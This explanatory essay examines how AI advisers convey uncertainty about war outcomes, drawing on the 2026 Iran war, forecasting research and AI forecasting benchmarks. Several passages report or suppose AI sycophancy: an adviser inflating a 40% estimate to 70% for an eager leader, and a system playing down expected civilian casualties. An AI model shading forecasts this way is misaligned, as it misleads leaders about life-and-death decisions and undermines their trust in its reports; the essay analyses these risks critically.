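# How an AI adviser should convey uncertainty about war outcomes to leaders

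## What leaders ask an AI adviser before a war

An AI adviser is an AI system that a leader or the leader's staff consults about a strategic decision. Most run on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language. A leader who is considering starting, joining or ending a war wants to know how it will turn out. Nobody can know that, so an adviser can at best give a forecast and say honestly how uncertain it is. The adviser has to make that uncertainty clear to a busy person who may already have a preferred answer.

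Armed forces already use AI in war on a large scale, but mostly to answer narrower, operational questions about what to strike, in which order, and with which weapon. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes software that merges intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts, and gives an analyst a ranked list of targets. Each target has a confidence level and an estimate of harm to nearby civilians. The analyst picks a target and asks for strike options, and the software pairs aircraft with munitions.

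Strategic advice concerns the purpose of the strikes: whether force will achieve the political aim, how long that will take, how much it will take in lives and money, and who else might join the war. The same software can in principle receive both targeting and strategic questions. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that Claude, Anthropic's language model, is reportedly part of the main American targeting platform. The important distinction is therefore between the kinds of question, and a good answer to one kind tells a leader very little about the other.

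### Thirteen thousand targets and no decision

The Iran war shows how much the two can differ. The United States and Israel attacked on February 28, 2026. Within 24 hours they had struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's command and intelligence platform, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The targets included Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. After a month they had struck 13,000. In July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted their target list.

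A deal in June seemed to some observers to have ended the war, including Perry (2026) in *The Iran war ended terribly for the US*. But in early August, International Business Times' *'The Forever War'* (2026) described a conflict entering its sixth month and a White House divided over strategy. In late November, Khamenei's son led Iran, Iranian forces were still hitting the American military presence in the region, and few oil tankers risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz.

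Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that militaries use these targeting systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. He said the systems do not address the bigger question of whether a faster pace of strikes leads to victory or strategic success. He thinks "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory" and have then been surprised.

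Former officials told O'Connor that the software largely did what its makers had programmed it to do. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, attributes the failure to strategic air power, which AI did not make effective. The war is therefore not a case of AI giving bad strategic advice, but it does show that a precise, fast-growing number (targets struck) can take the place of an estimate that nobody has made. A commander could count targets every evening but had no comparable measure of how close Iran's government was to giving in.

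The operational answers can also be badly wrong. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's figures. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI; as of late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. Strategic forecasts are even harder to check. Investigators can go back to a bomb site within days, but a forecast about the end of a war may take years to come due. Someone who had predicted in February that the war would be over by July could have claimed in June to be right. Checking a forecast also requires that someone wrote it down in a form that can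 be checked.

A deeper reason strategic questions are harder is that they depend on how people will interact. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, distinguishes such predictions from those that rest on physical laws. It warns that they lack both accurate models and directly observed data, and that data about war is scarce in any case. In War Room (2024), the online journal of the US Army War College, William Barry and Blair Wilcox described an early American experiment in which an "AI-enabled strategic advisor" served 23 two-star officers in a wargame about a humanitarian crisis in the Pacific. They hoped that planners would one day consult it about escalation risks and likely outcomes. In the exchange they reported, however, an officer asked how long a mechanized battalion would need to drive from a port to its objective with no more than 20 meters between vehicles, and the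 system calculated about six hours. Distance, speed and the length of the column determine that answer, but no similar calculation can settle whether a rival government will back down.

### Who has asked, as far as anyone knows

President Donald Trump spent hours in December 2025 questioning Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, while Musk was visiting the Oval Office, according to a TIME passage reproduced in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026). He asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. An official who was there said Grok described Maduro as a dictator who ruled by repression and had little public support. In TIME's paraphrase, Grok predicted that "many Venezuelans would likely celebrate his downfall." US forces seized Maduro the next month, and people celebrated in the streets. Officials said Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

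This episode should not be given much weight. *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), an AFP report in The Korea Times, says no evidence has emerged that the answer determined the operation. The question also covered only a small part of what a leader would need to know, since crowds may cheer on the day of a capture whether or not the country is governable a year later. The words "many" and "likely" were also vague enough to fit almost any outcome.

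The rest of the record is thin. TIME's account of the exchange rests on one unnamed official. On October 28, 2026, two senior Democrats in Congress, working from press reports, wrote to ask Trump whether he had been soliciting Grok's advice. In the letter, which House Judiciary Democrats (2026) published, they told him that the law requires him to preserve the prompts and outputs. Even less is public about Iran. The reporting on Grok does not establish whether Trump or anyone on his staff asked a language model before February 28 if attacking Iran would work, or what it answered. It also does not establish what leaders elsewhere do. Official remarks are also vague. In March, Cooper praised "advanced AI tools" that let leaders decide faster than the enemy can react, which could describe almost any use.

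A leader's staff may be the ones who put the question to an AI. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) relays a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific who asked a chatbot to analyze the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the Iran war. This led to an intelligence report alleging that the ship carried components for a nuclear weapons program. According to House Judiciary Democrats, the military was preparing to intercept the ship based on that report when officials discovered that its author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

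Two warnings from 2026 are that AI could reinforce what leaders and commanders already believe, a separate problem from plain error. Keren Yarhi-Milo, dean of Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs, studies how leaders decide to use force. In *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, Yarhi-Milo (2026) sees a real risk that AI will amplify leaders' biases, "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis." Five months earlier, on June 9, PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's armed forces, called AI models' tendency to cater to their users a "severe threat" to military decisions, according to a summary in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026). The newspaper traced the problem to training methods and human feedback. It expected such models to seal commanders into "information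 cocoons", validate choices already made and raise the odds of strategic miscalculation.

This tendency to shape an answer to please the person asking, at the expense of accuracy, is called sycophancy. A Columbia dean and a Chinese military newspaper both worry about it, but their agreement is weak evidence of how often it happens. The Grok episode doesn't settle the question, because a welcome answer can also be true. To find out whether Grok shaped its answer to please, someone would have to ask it the same question on behalf of a president who hoped to hear the opposite.

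### How to tell a good forecast from a bad one

Suppose a president is considering air strikes on a neighboring state and asks an AI adviser three questions. The numbers here are invented. The last column is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

| Claim | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
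| The strikes destroy the known missile sites within a month | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| The neighbor's government accepts the president's terms within six months | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| A third country enters the war within six months | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The average of the last column is the Brier score, the most common measure of forecasting accuracy. Here it is 0.54 divided by 3, or 0.18. Lower is better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, so this adviser did better than that. But nine-tenths of the adviser's error comes from the second claim, the only one about whether the war achieves its purpose. An adviser can earn a respectable average by doing well on questions about missile sites and still be of little use on the question that should decide whether to go to war.

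One miss cannot show that the 70% forecast was a mistake. An adviser is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen, so about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability should come true and about 30% should fail. Judging calibration takes many forecasts. A president who fires the adviser over this one miss, or decides that a chatbot is ingenious after one hit, is reasoning badly.

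A base rate, the frequency of an outcome in comparable past cases, could have made the president suspicious of the 70% in advance. If the staff had looked up ten earlier air campaigns with similar aims and found that the targeted government gave in three times, the base rate would have been 30%. An adviser may have excellent reasons for going from 30% to 70%, but it should explain them to the president. The staff should also say which campaigns they counted as comparable, because adding those in which ground troops also invaded could change the figure a good deal.

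An adviser that relied on the base rate and gave 30% for each of those ten campaigns would have been perfectly calibrated, but it would have given no hint about which three governments would yield. It would have lacked discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. A second adviser that gave 60% for the three governments that yielded and 50% for the seven that held out would have discriminated perfectly. Yet its Brier score would be 0.223, slightly worse than the first adviser's 0.21, because a president who heard "50%" seven times would have expected three or four successes and got none. A leader needs both calibration and discrimination, and a single score combines the two.

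None of these measures shows whether a probability reflects chance or a lack of knowledge. The 70% might mean that the neighbor's war cabinet is split and will vote next week, and its members do not yet know how they will vote. That doubt is chance, or close to it, and more spying will not remove it. Or the cabinet might have voted yesterday and the adviser has not heard the result, in which case waiting a week might move the 70% close to 0 or 100. CSET gives "What will the enemy do?" as an example of a question whose uncertainty nobody can fully eliminate, which seems right, though most real cases mix the two kinds. When much of the doubt comes from a lack of knowledge, a president should weigh the benefit of waiting against the risks of delay, but the probability alone does not show that waiting would help.

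### Four ways the advice can fail

The simplest failure is a wrong estimate, such as 70% when the evidence supported 30%. The adviser may have left out the base rate, or past wars may have provided too little data.

A reasonable estimate can also reach leaders without the reasons to doubt it. The adviser may not mention that its 70% estimate depends on a guess about a divided cabinet, or a staff member may cut the caveat to fit the page. The officers preparing to intercept the Chinese ship did not know that their report relied on a chatbot's reading of a manifest.

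An adviser may also change its estimate to please the leader. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that plays down expected civilian casualties when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. If the president's question sounds eager, an adviser whose best estimate is 40% might say 70%. The president could not distinguish this from an honest 70% by reading the answer alone.

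Last, the president can misunderstand the adviser. The adviser may say 70% and explain why, and the president may take it for a yes. Or the adviser may say that crowds will probably celebrate, and the president may hear that the operation will succeed. An aide might then leave out the probability altogether and tell the cabinet "the AI says it will work."

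## How well people predict wars

Without an AI adviser, a leader would ask generals, diplomats and intelligence analysts, so an AI has to beat their record. That record is hard to establish because officials rarely attach numbers to their judgments, governments keep many of the most important judgments secret, and wars are too rare to provide many outcomes to check forecasts against. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organizations do not track how accurate their forecasts are.

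*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) contains the largest public collection of officials' probability estimates. Between 2015 and 2023, Jeffrey Friedman of Dartmouth College surveyed 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners who were studying at four military education programs, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College. About three-quarters were serving officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. Each official estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for instance that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined, which produced 63,130 estimates in total.

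### Confident officials

When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All nineteen groups that took the survey were overconfident, with little difference between soldiers and civilians, men and women, or Americans and non-Americans.

Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. Sixteen percent did worse than they would have done, on average, by picking probabilities at random.

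The officials did give higher probabilities to statements that were more often true, but their overconfidence raised their error more than this knowledge reduced it. For every 100 statements they rated at 90%, about 57 were true and 43 were false. Each true statement adds 0.01 to the total error and each false one adds 0.81, for an average of 0.354. If the officials had said 60% for all 100, the average would have been 0.246, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. Friedman calculates that 96% of the officials would have improved their scores by attaching less certainty to every answer they gave.

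Officials were also more prone to believe false claims than to dismiss true ones. Statements they rated at 10% were true 32% of the time, a gap of 22 percentage points, while statements they rated at 90% were true 57% of the time, a gap of 33 points. To check whether the wording of the questions had caused this, Friedman wrote pairs of opposite questions and randomly gave each official one from each pair. For example, half estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. Both cannot be true, so the two average answers should add up to at most 100%. Across 280 questions, they added up to 110% on average, and the sum was above 100% for 244 of them.

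Friedman suspects that people find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false. If so, a president who asks "Will the strikes work?" will get a more optimistic answer than one who asks "Will the strikes fail?", even from the same staff. Testers can ask a language model such pairs of questions too. Friedman recommends asking about several possibilities at once. In 2002 American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminum tubes to enrich uranium. The tubes were for conventional rockets, and some evidence already supported that explanation. Friedman thinks the analysts' focus on the nuclear question may have made the mistake more likely.

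About two minutes of reading made officials less overconfident. Friedman randomly chose 689 officials to read a short explanation, with a graph, of how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who had not read it, and nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution. Their score was still worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. Each official took only one survey, so the experiment could not show whether the caution lasted.

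These numbers are not a reliable estimate of the error rate of government advice, because the officials answered quickly and had no stake in the result. Friedman himself treats the survey as a measure of intuition. Only about 4% of the estimates were forecasts, and the rest concerned facts anyone could have looked up. The officials were even more overconfident in their forecasts, but those questions may have been harder. They were still overconfident when they could answer in words such as "almost certain".

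Still, intuition sometimes decides whether a country goes to war. Friedman gives the example of the invasion of Iraq. Senior members of the George W. Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks before invading. They assumed that American forces could easily stabilize the country once Saddam Hussein was gone.

### Cautious analysts

Forecasts in written intelligence can be accurate. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts had made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. One forecast gave a 1-in-10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Overall, 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%. The analysts' Brier score, on which lower is better, was 0.074, while always giving the base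 rate would have scored 0.240.

The Canadians also erred in the opposite direction from Friedman's officials, by being underconfident. Events they called likely happened more often than they had predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often. The bias was stronger on hard questions and on those that mattered more for policy.

Mandel and Barnes think accountability may explain this. An analyst drafting a forecast usually consults other experts and has to defend it to a manager, who has the final say. Readers in government will remember an embarrassing mistake. Friedman's officials faced none of that, and neither did the political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who knew he would analyze their forecasts anonymously and in bulk. Tetlock's experts were overconfident, and even the best experts' forecasts explained only about 20% of the variation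 in outcomes, compared with 76% for the Canadian analysts' forecasts.

The explanation is plausible, but analysts were not randomly assigned to demanding bosses, and the two groups differed in many other ways. The Canadians wrote their own claims about regions they knew, whereas Friedman's officials answered set survey questions. Specialists who choose what to predict can avoid questions that nobody could answer. Mandel and Barnes also could not score about a fifth of the numerical forecasts unambiguously, mostly because the analysts had defined the events too vaguely. Giving those cases partial credit raised the Brier score only to 0.090, which is still very good.

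They later extended the work to 3,622 forecasts in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*. The 2,013 forecasts that were clear enough to code were again accurate and underconfident. The results did not support the suspicion that the analysts had done well mainly because their topics were easy.

Other research falls in between. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller's study of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates, which were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. He also cites Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner, who studied 99 forecasts by US analysts and found them overconfident on some subjects, underconfident on others and poorly calibrated overall. In the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament with more than 2,000 volunteers, events that participants gave a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time. The project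 also identified a small group of superforecasters, whose predictions were far more accurate than most.

A leader might hope to correct for these biases with simple arithmetic. Mandel and Barnes tried this on the Canadian forecasts by raising the odds behind each one to the power of 2.2. If *f* is the original probability, the corrected one is

*f*^2.2 / (*f*^2.2 + (1 − *f*)^2.2)

The correction turns a forecast of 75% (odds of 3 to 1) into one of 92% (odds of about 11 to 1). It cut the average gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. Applied to Friedman's officials, the same formula would have made their overconfidence worse, turning their 90% claims into 99% claims when only 57% of them were true. Mandel and Barnes warn other agencies not to copy the correction without studying their own forecasts first. The same warning applies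 to an AI adviser, because nobody can infer its bias from the habits of the officials it might replace.

The analysts in Ottawa put their probabilities, which turned out to be very good, only in internal versions of the reports. The leaders who read the finished versions never saw those numbers.

### Counting soldiers and steel

Even a perfectly calibrated adviser can do little if the outcomes of wars are mostly unpredictable. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the balance of forces, as political scientists usually measure it, predicts the outcomes of militarized disputes barely better than random guessing. The usual measure is the capability ratio, which is roughly one state's share of the two sides' combined soldiers, military spending, population and industry. Militarized disputes are those in which states threaten, display or use force against each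 other.

Carroll and Kenkel then used machine learning to build a better measure from the same data, called the Dispute Outcome Expectations score. *The Balance of Power and War*, an online chapter on measures of power, explains that their method treats each ingredient as a separate predictor, rather than merging them all into a single ratio, and combines several statistical models. The score gives the probability that country A would win if it fought country B. It predicted dispute outcomes about ten times as well as the capability ratio did. When Carroll and Kenkel substituted it for the ratio in 18 earlier studies of pairs of states, the statistical models usually fit better, including on data not used to fit them.

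The better predictions used no new information, so part of the ratio's failure came from the formula. But predictions could still be poor after a tenfold improvement. If the ratio removed 1% of a guesser's error, the better predictions would remove 10% and leave 90%. The score also covers many disputes that never became wars, and it measures only predictions of who wins, which is a small part of what a president needs to know.

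Raw power should also be a poor predictor of who wins because governments can compare their military strength beforehand. A state that is obviously outmatched has good reason to give in without fighting, so the disputes that become wars will tend to be those in which the weaker side thinks it has a chance, perhaps because of something missing from the statistics.

### When both sides expect to win

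If two governments each believe they have a 70% chance of winning a war against the other, at least one of them is too confident, because their chances cannot add up to more than 100%. Political scientists call this mutual optimism, and many of them think it helps cause wars.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates the logic with two states that have to divide $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each side $20 and gives the winner the whole $100. If both know their chances are even, war is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, minus the $20). Many splits would give both sides more than $30, and any of these is better for both than fighting.

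If two sides are dividing $100, war would cost each of them $20, and each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, then war seems to be worth $50 to each. The only division that neither would reject is an even split. If war would cost each side only $10, each will hold out for at least $60, so no division of the $100 can satisfy both. In general, a deal is impossible when the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 100% by an amount larger than their combined costs of war, measured as a share of what is at stake.

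The paired questions in Friedman's survey give a rough sense of scale, although the officials he surveyed were not estimating their own countries' chances of victory. If two governments' estimates of their own chances added up to 110%, that alone would eliminate a quarter of the possible deals in Fearon's original example.

Two sensible governments may disagree badly about the odds in a war because they are carried away by nationalism, or because their analysts reached different conclusions about a complicated problem. Each may also have secrets about its weapons, plans or allies. Fearon argues that secrets alone don't explain war, since each government knows the other has them, and the two could share what they know, agree on the odds and avoid fighting. They don't because each has an incentive to mislead the other about its strength and its willingness to fight.

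Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, go further and argue that mutual optimism cannot lead rational governments to war. In their example, Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. They can bet on who rolled higher if both agree and each pays a small fee. A naive Alice would bet with a 4. But Bob will refuse with a 3 or less, so if he agrees, she can at best tie. She should therefore refuse with a 4, and so should Bob. Anyone who still agrees must have a 5 or a 6, which makes a 5 a bad bet too. Two players with 6s would tie and lose the fee, so nobody bets. By the same reasoning, a government should treat its rival's willingness to fight as evidence that the rival is stronger than it looks.

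Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, identify the weak point in Fey and Ramsay's argument, which assumes that either side can impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. Real governments often have to make concessions to avoid war, and they don't know how large those concessions must be.

A version of Slantchev and Tarar's model with invented numbers shows how this can end in war. A government must offer its rival part of the $100, and the rival will attack if war is worth more to it than the offer. War costs each side $10. A weak rival would win 20% of the time, and a strong one 70% of the time. The government thinks there is an 80% chance that its rival is weak and a 20% chance that it is strong. Averaged over both possibilities, the government's chance of winning is 70%.

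Suppose a government and its rival are dividing $100, and the government thinks there is an 80% chance that the rival is weak. A weak rival would accept $10, while a strong one would insist on $60. Offering $60 guarantees peace and leaves the government with $40. Offering $10 leaves it with $90 if the rival is weak but leads to war if the rival is strong. The government would win that war 30% of the time and pay $10 to fight it, so the war is worth only $20 to the government. The low offer is therefore worth $76 on average, and the government takes the risk. If the rival is strong, it refuses and attacks. Each side had estimated its own chance of winning at 70%, and neither had reasoned badly.

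In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay argue that when either side can start a war, mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war. Slantchev and Tarar seem to be right that mutual optimism can lead rational governments into war. But Fey and Ramsay's point about evidence still holds, and it should matter more to a leader than which model of war is best. In the example, only a strong rival refuses the $10, so after a refusal the government's chance of winning falls from 70% to 30%.

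The question "What are our chances in a war with them?" is too vague. An adviser could answer 70%, be perfectly calibrated across all the rivals the government might face, and still mislead the leader about the wars that actually happen. The leader needs a conditional forecast of the chance of winning given that the rival has looked at its own forces and chosen to fight.

### Kyiv in 72 hours

On February 2 and 3, 2022, three weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the highest-ranking American officer, briefed members of Congress behind closed doors. He said that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours and that the invasion could kill 15,000 Ukrainian and 4,000 Russian troops, according to congressional sources quoted in Fox News' *Gen. Milley says Kyiv could fall within 72 hours*.

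Kyiv did not fall, and in early April Milley told Congress that the war could last "years", Fox News reported. By November he put the number of Russian soldiers killed or injured at "well over" 100,000 (Copp, 2022, *‘Well over’ 100,000 Russian troops killed or injured in Ukraine*). That figure includes the injured, so it isn't directly comparable with the early estimate of 4,000 deaths, but that estimate was plainly for a much shorter war.

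The forecast may have been overconfident, but the public accounts don't settle this because they give no probability, and "could fall" is compatible with a 20% chance or a 90% chance. Lawmakers heard a precise number of hours without a probability attached.

Moscow seems to have expected something similar. Carafano (2022), in *Why Gen. Milley's Ukraine War Prediction Missed by a Mile*, writes that part of President Vladimir Putin's problem was that the Ukrainians did not collapse as his plan required. Because the two hostile governments had separate intelligence services, anyone who knew in February that both apparently expected Ukraine to give way quickly could have taken their agreement as confirmation. But both may have made the same mistake about how hard Ukrainians would fight.

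## How accurate AI forecasters are, in general and on war

The most accurate AI forecasting systems usually put an ordinary language model inside a scaffold. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a scaffold as a program that leads the model through a long research process with prompts, tools and advice about when to split off parts of the work. These systems therefore do much more than answer a single prompt, such as a staff member's one-sentence question to a chatbot about the odds of a war.

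### From a question to a probability

Suppose the president from the earlier example asks such a system whether the neighbor's government will accept terms within six months of the strikes. Someone must first define what counts as acceptance. The system then splits the question into smaller ones, such as whether the neighbor's cabinet is divided and whether it has given in to threats before. It writes search queries, collects recent articles and discards those that are irrelevant or out of date. Cassi AI's system, one of the most accurate, works roughly like this, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026).

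Next, the system can start from the base rate, 30% in that example, and look for reasons to go higher or lower. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI systems ("bots"), has published the prompt its bots use for yes-or-no questions. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, how the answer could be no, and how it could be yes. Metaculus also tells the model that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

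A single run can produce a poor forecast, so many systems forecast the same question several times. Five runs might give 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 60%, the last perhaps because it gave too much weight to one report about secret talks. The median is 30%, and the 60% forecast hardly affects it. Cassi's system uses several models, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final probability.

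Metaculus surveyed 39 developers from its fall 2025 tournament and concluded that the scaffolding around a model makes a much larger difference once everyone is using the leading models. Two advisers built on the same model may therefore differ a good deal in accuracy, and a general who uses an ordinary chatbot may not get forecasts as accurate as the tournament winner's.

### Nearly level with the best people

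The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent events. The other half come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where a crowd has already estimated the probability of each event.

In July 2026 the institute reported that several systems had likely reached parity with the superforecasters. If Cassi's top-ranked system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI had done before. These results are good evidence that the superforecasters do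 not have a large lead over these systems, but they do not prove that the two are equally accurate.

Metaculus separately compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. Both teams answer the same questions during the same season, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Statistically clear win for professionals |
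|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of 0 would mean that the teams did equally well. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability), where both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. If the professionals gave that outcome 70%, the bots would score about −20 for giving it 57% and about −1.4 for giving it 69%.

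Wilson (2026) points out in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. The spring result came from 99 questions, and its 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have had a modest real advantage. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did so in summer. The result also depends on picking good bots, since a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08.

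Some forecasters now rate AI more highly than they used to. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judged them close to human performance and noted that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament open to people and bots. He works with Preseen, which builds such agents, so he isn't neutral, but the rankings are public.

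### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (July 2026) makes the most pointed criticism of the ForecastBench result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the answer.

Its first objection is that the human forecasts in the comparison date from July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly revised their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and update as news arrives. To compare these old forecasts with new AI ones, the institute uses a statistical extrapolation that it says grows less reliable with time. It has announced a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

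The Metaculus results address part of this objection, because the professionals there face the same new questions as the bots. In July, Good Judgment could still cite Metaculus as evidence that professionals had led every contest "by a large margin", but the margin was almost nothing in the spring and summer results, published in September and December. Neither test shows how AI would do against a team of superforecasters who argue with each other and revise their forecasts for months.

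Good Judgment also suspects that the AI systems copy market prices. For each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's price, which works as a probability. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A system that repeated the price would appear skilled without having done any forecasting.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, examines 423,396 market forecasts to see what copying the market price could explain. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, so most would have done better by copying it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters both did better than the market, but neither result is statistically significant after correcting for testing 527 entries. The superforecasters had seen the prices too, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

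So copying alone does not explain why Cassi's system ranks so high. But seeing the market price helps a lot. ForecastBench ran its own, simpler models on the same questions with and without the price. On its scale, higher is better, and always answering 50% scores 50. The models' typical score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. No market will have priced the consequences of an attack that a leader is still considering in secret, so an adviser would have to forecast them without a price. Cassi's system might do that much better than these simple models, but its ranking doesn't show that it would, because the ranking is based on questions that come with a price.

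Good Judgment's third objection is that the questions don't resemble those that decision-makers ask. One of its examples of supposed market questions is whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo. Dominus found that half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so the crowd considered them almost settled. Metaculus's questions are newer to everyone, but typical ones ask how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter or whether OpenAI will file to sell shares by March. Every question in its spring tournament resolved within about five months.

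This objection is largely right. Good Judgment reports that in a Financial Times test, an AI system matched the market on US interest-rate decisions but relied heavily on market prices to do so. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters stayed at 100% for a cut, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, though that is only one forecast. The broader results show that AI can match excellent forecasters on a wide mix of short-term questions, but few of those questions concern whether a war will achieve its aims.

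### Why old wars make poor tests

Testing AI on the hundreds of wars that have already ended may not measure its forecasting skill, because a language model's training data includes accounts of those wars. Suppose a tester asks a model trained in 2025 to estimate, as if it were early February 2022, the chance that Kyiv falls within 72 hours of a Russian invasion. The training data contains many accounts of how Kyiv held out, so a low probability may reflect only those accounts.

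Researchers call it leakage when a forecaster receives information about the outcome it is supposed to predict. Telling a model to forget what happened does not help much. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites research showing that models told to pretend they don't know the outcome forecast differently from models that really don't know it.

Search tools can also reveal what happened after the forecast date. A newspaper may publish a story on Monday and add Thursday's events to the same page, so a search limited to Monday's stories can return Thursday's news. The choice of questions can hint at later events too. Someone who now writes questions about 2022 will probably ask about Kyiv because of what happened there.

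Leakage spoils a test because nobody can correct the score for it afterwards. It makes a model look more accurate than it is, probably most of all on famous wars, which its training data covers most. The score then gives a leader false confidence about the next war, whose outcome is in no model's training data. A fair test needs a war that began after the model's training ended, and there are few of those.

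### Forty-two questions about Iran

The Iran war was such a case. Li and colleagues picked 11 points in time between February 27 and March 6, 2026, from the eve of the first strikes to Iran's apology to its neighbors. At each point, they gave five models news articles from 12 outlets and asked three to five questions, 42 in all. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, a small version of Qwen3.5 and a light version of Gemini 3.1 Flash. All were recent at the time, but newer models have since overtaken them. Each model answered each question once, without a scaffold and without searching for information itself.

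Li and colleagues scored the answers as 1 minus the average gap between probability and outcome. A perfect forecaster would score 1, and one who always answered 50% would score 0.5. The five models averaged 0.72.

| Theme | Example | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic shocks | Will natural gas prices rise significantly? | 9 | 0.79 |
| Outbreak of the war | Will Iran retaliate militarily? | 13 | 0.74 |
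| Widening of the war | Will Britain become directly involved? | 13 | 0.67 |
| Political signals | Will Iran begin to pursue a ceasefire? | 7 | 0.67 |

The pattern fits the earlier distinction between questions about physical constraints and questions about how people will interact. When Qatar stops producing gas, prices tend to rise whatever anyone intends. But each theme had so few questions that differences in their difficulty could explain much of the gap. Within the theme of the widening war, for example, the average score was 0.91 on whether anyone would use nuclear weapons and 0.18 on whether Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments. Gemini put the probability of withdrawal at about 95%, but it had not happened when Li and colleagues stopped counting. They allowed at least a week for each event, so some events they recorded as not happening may only have been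 delayed.

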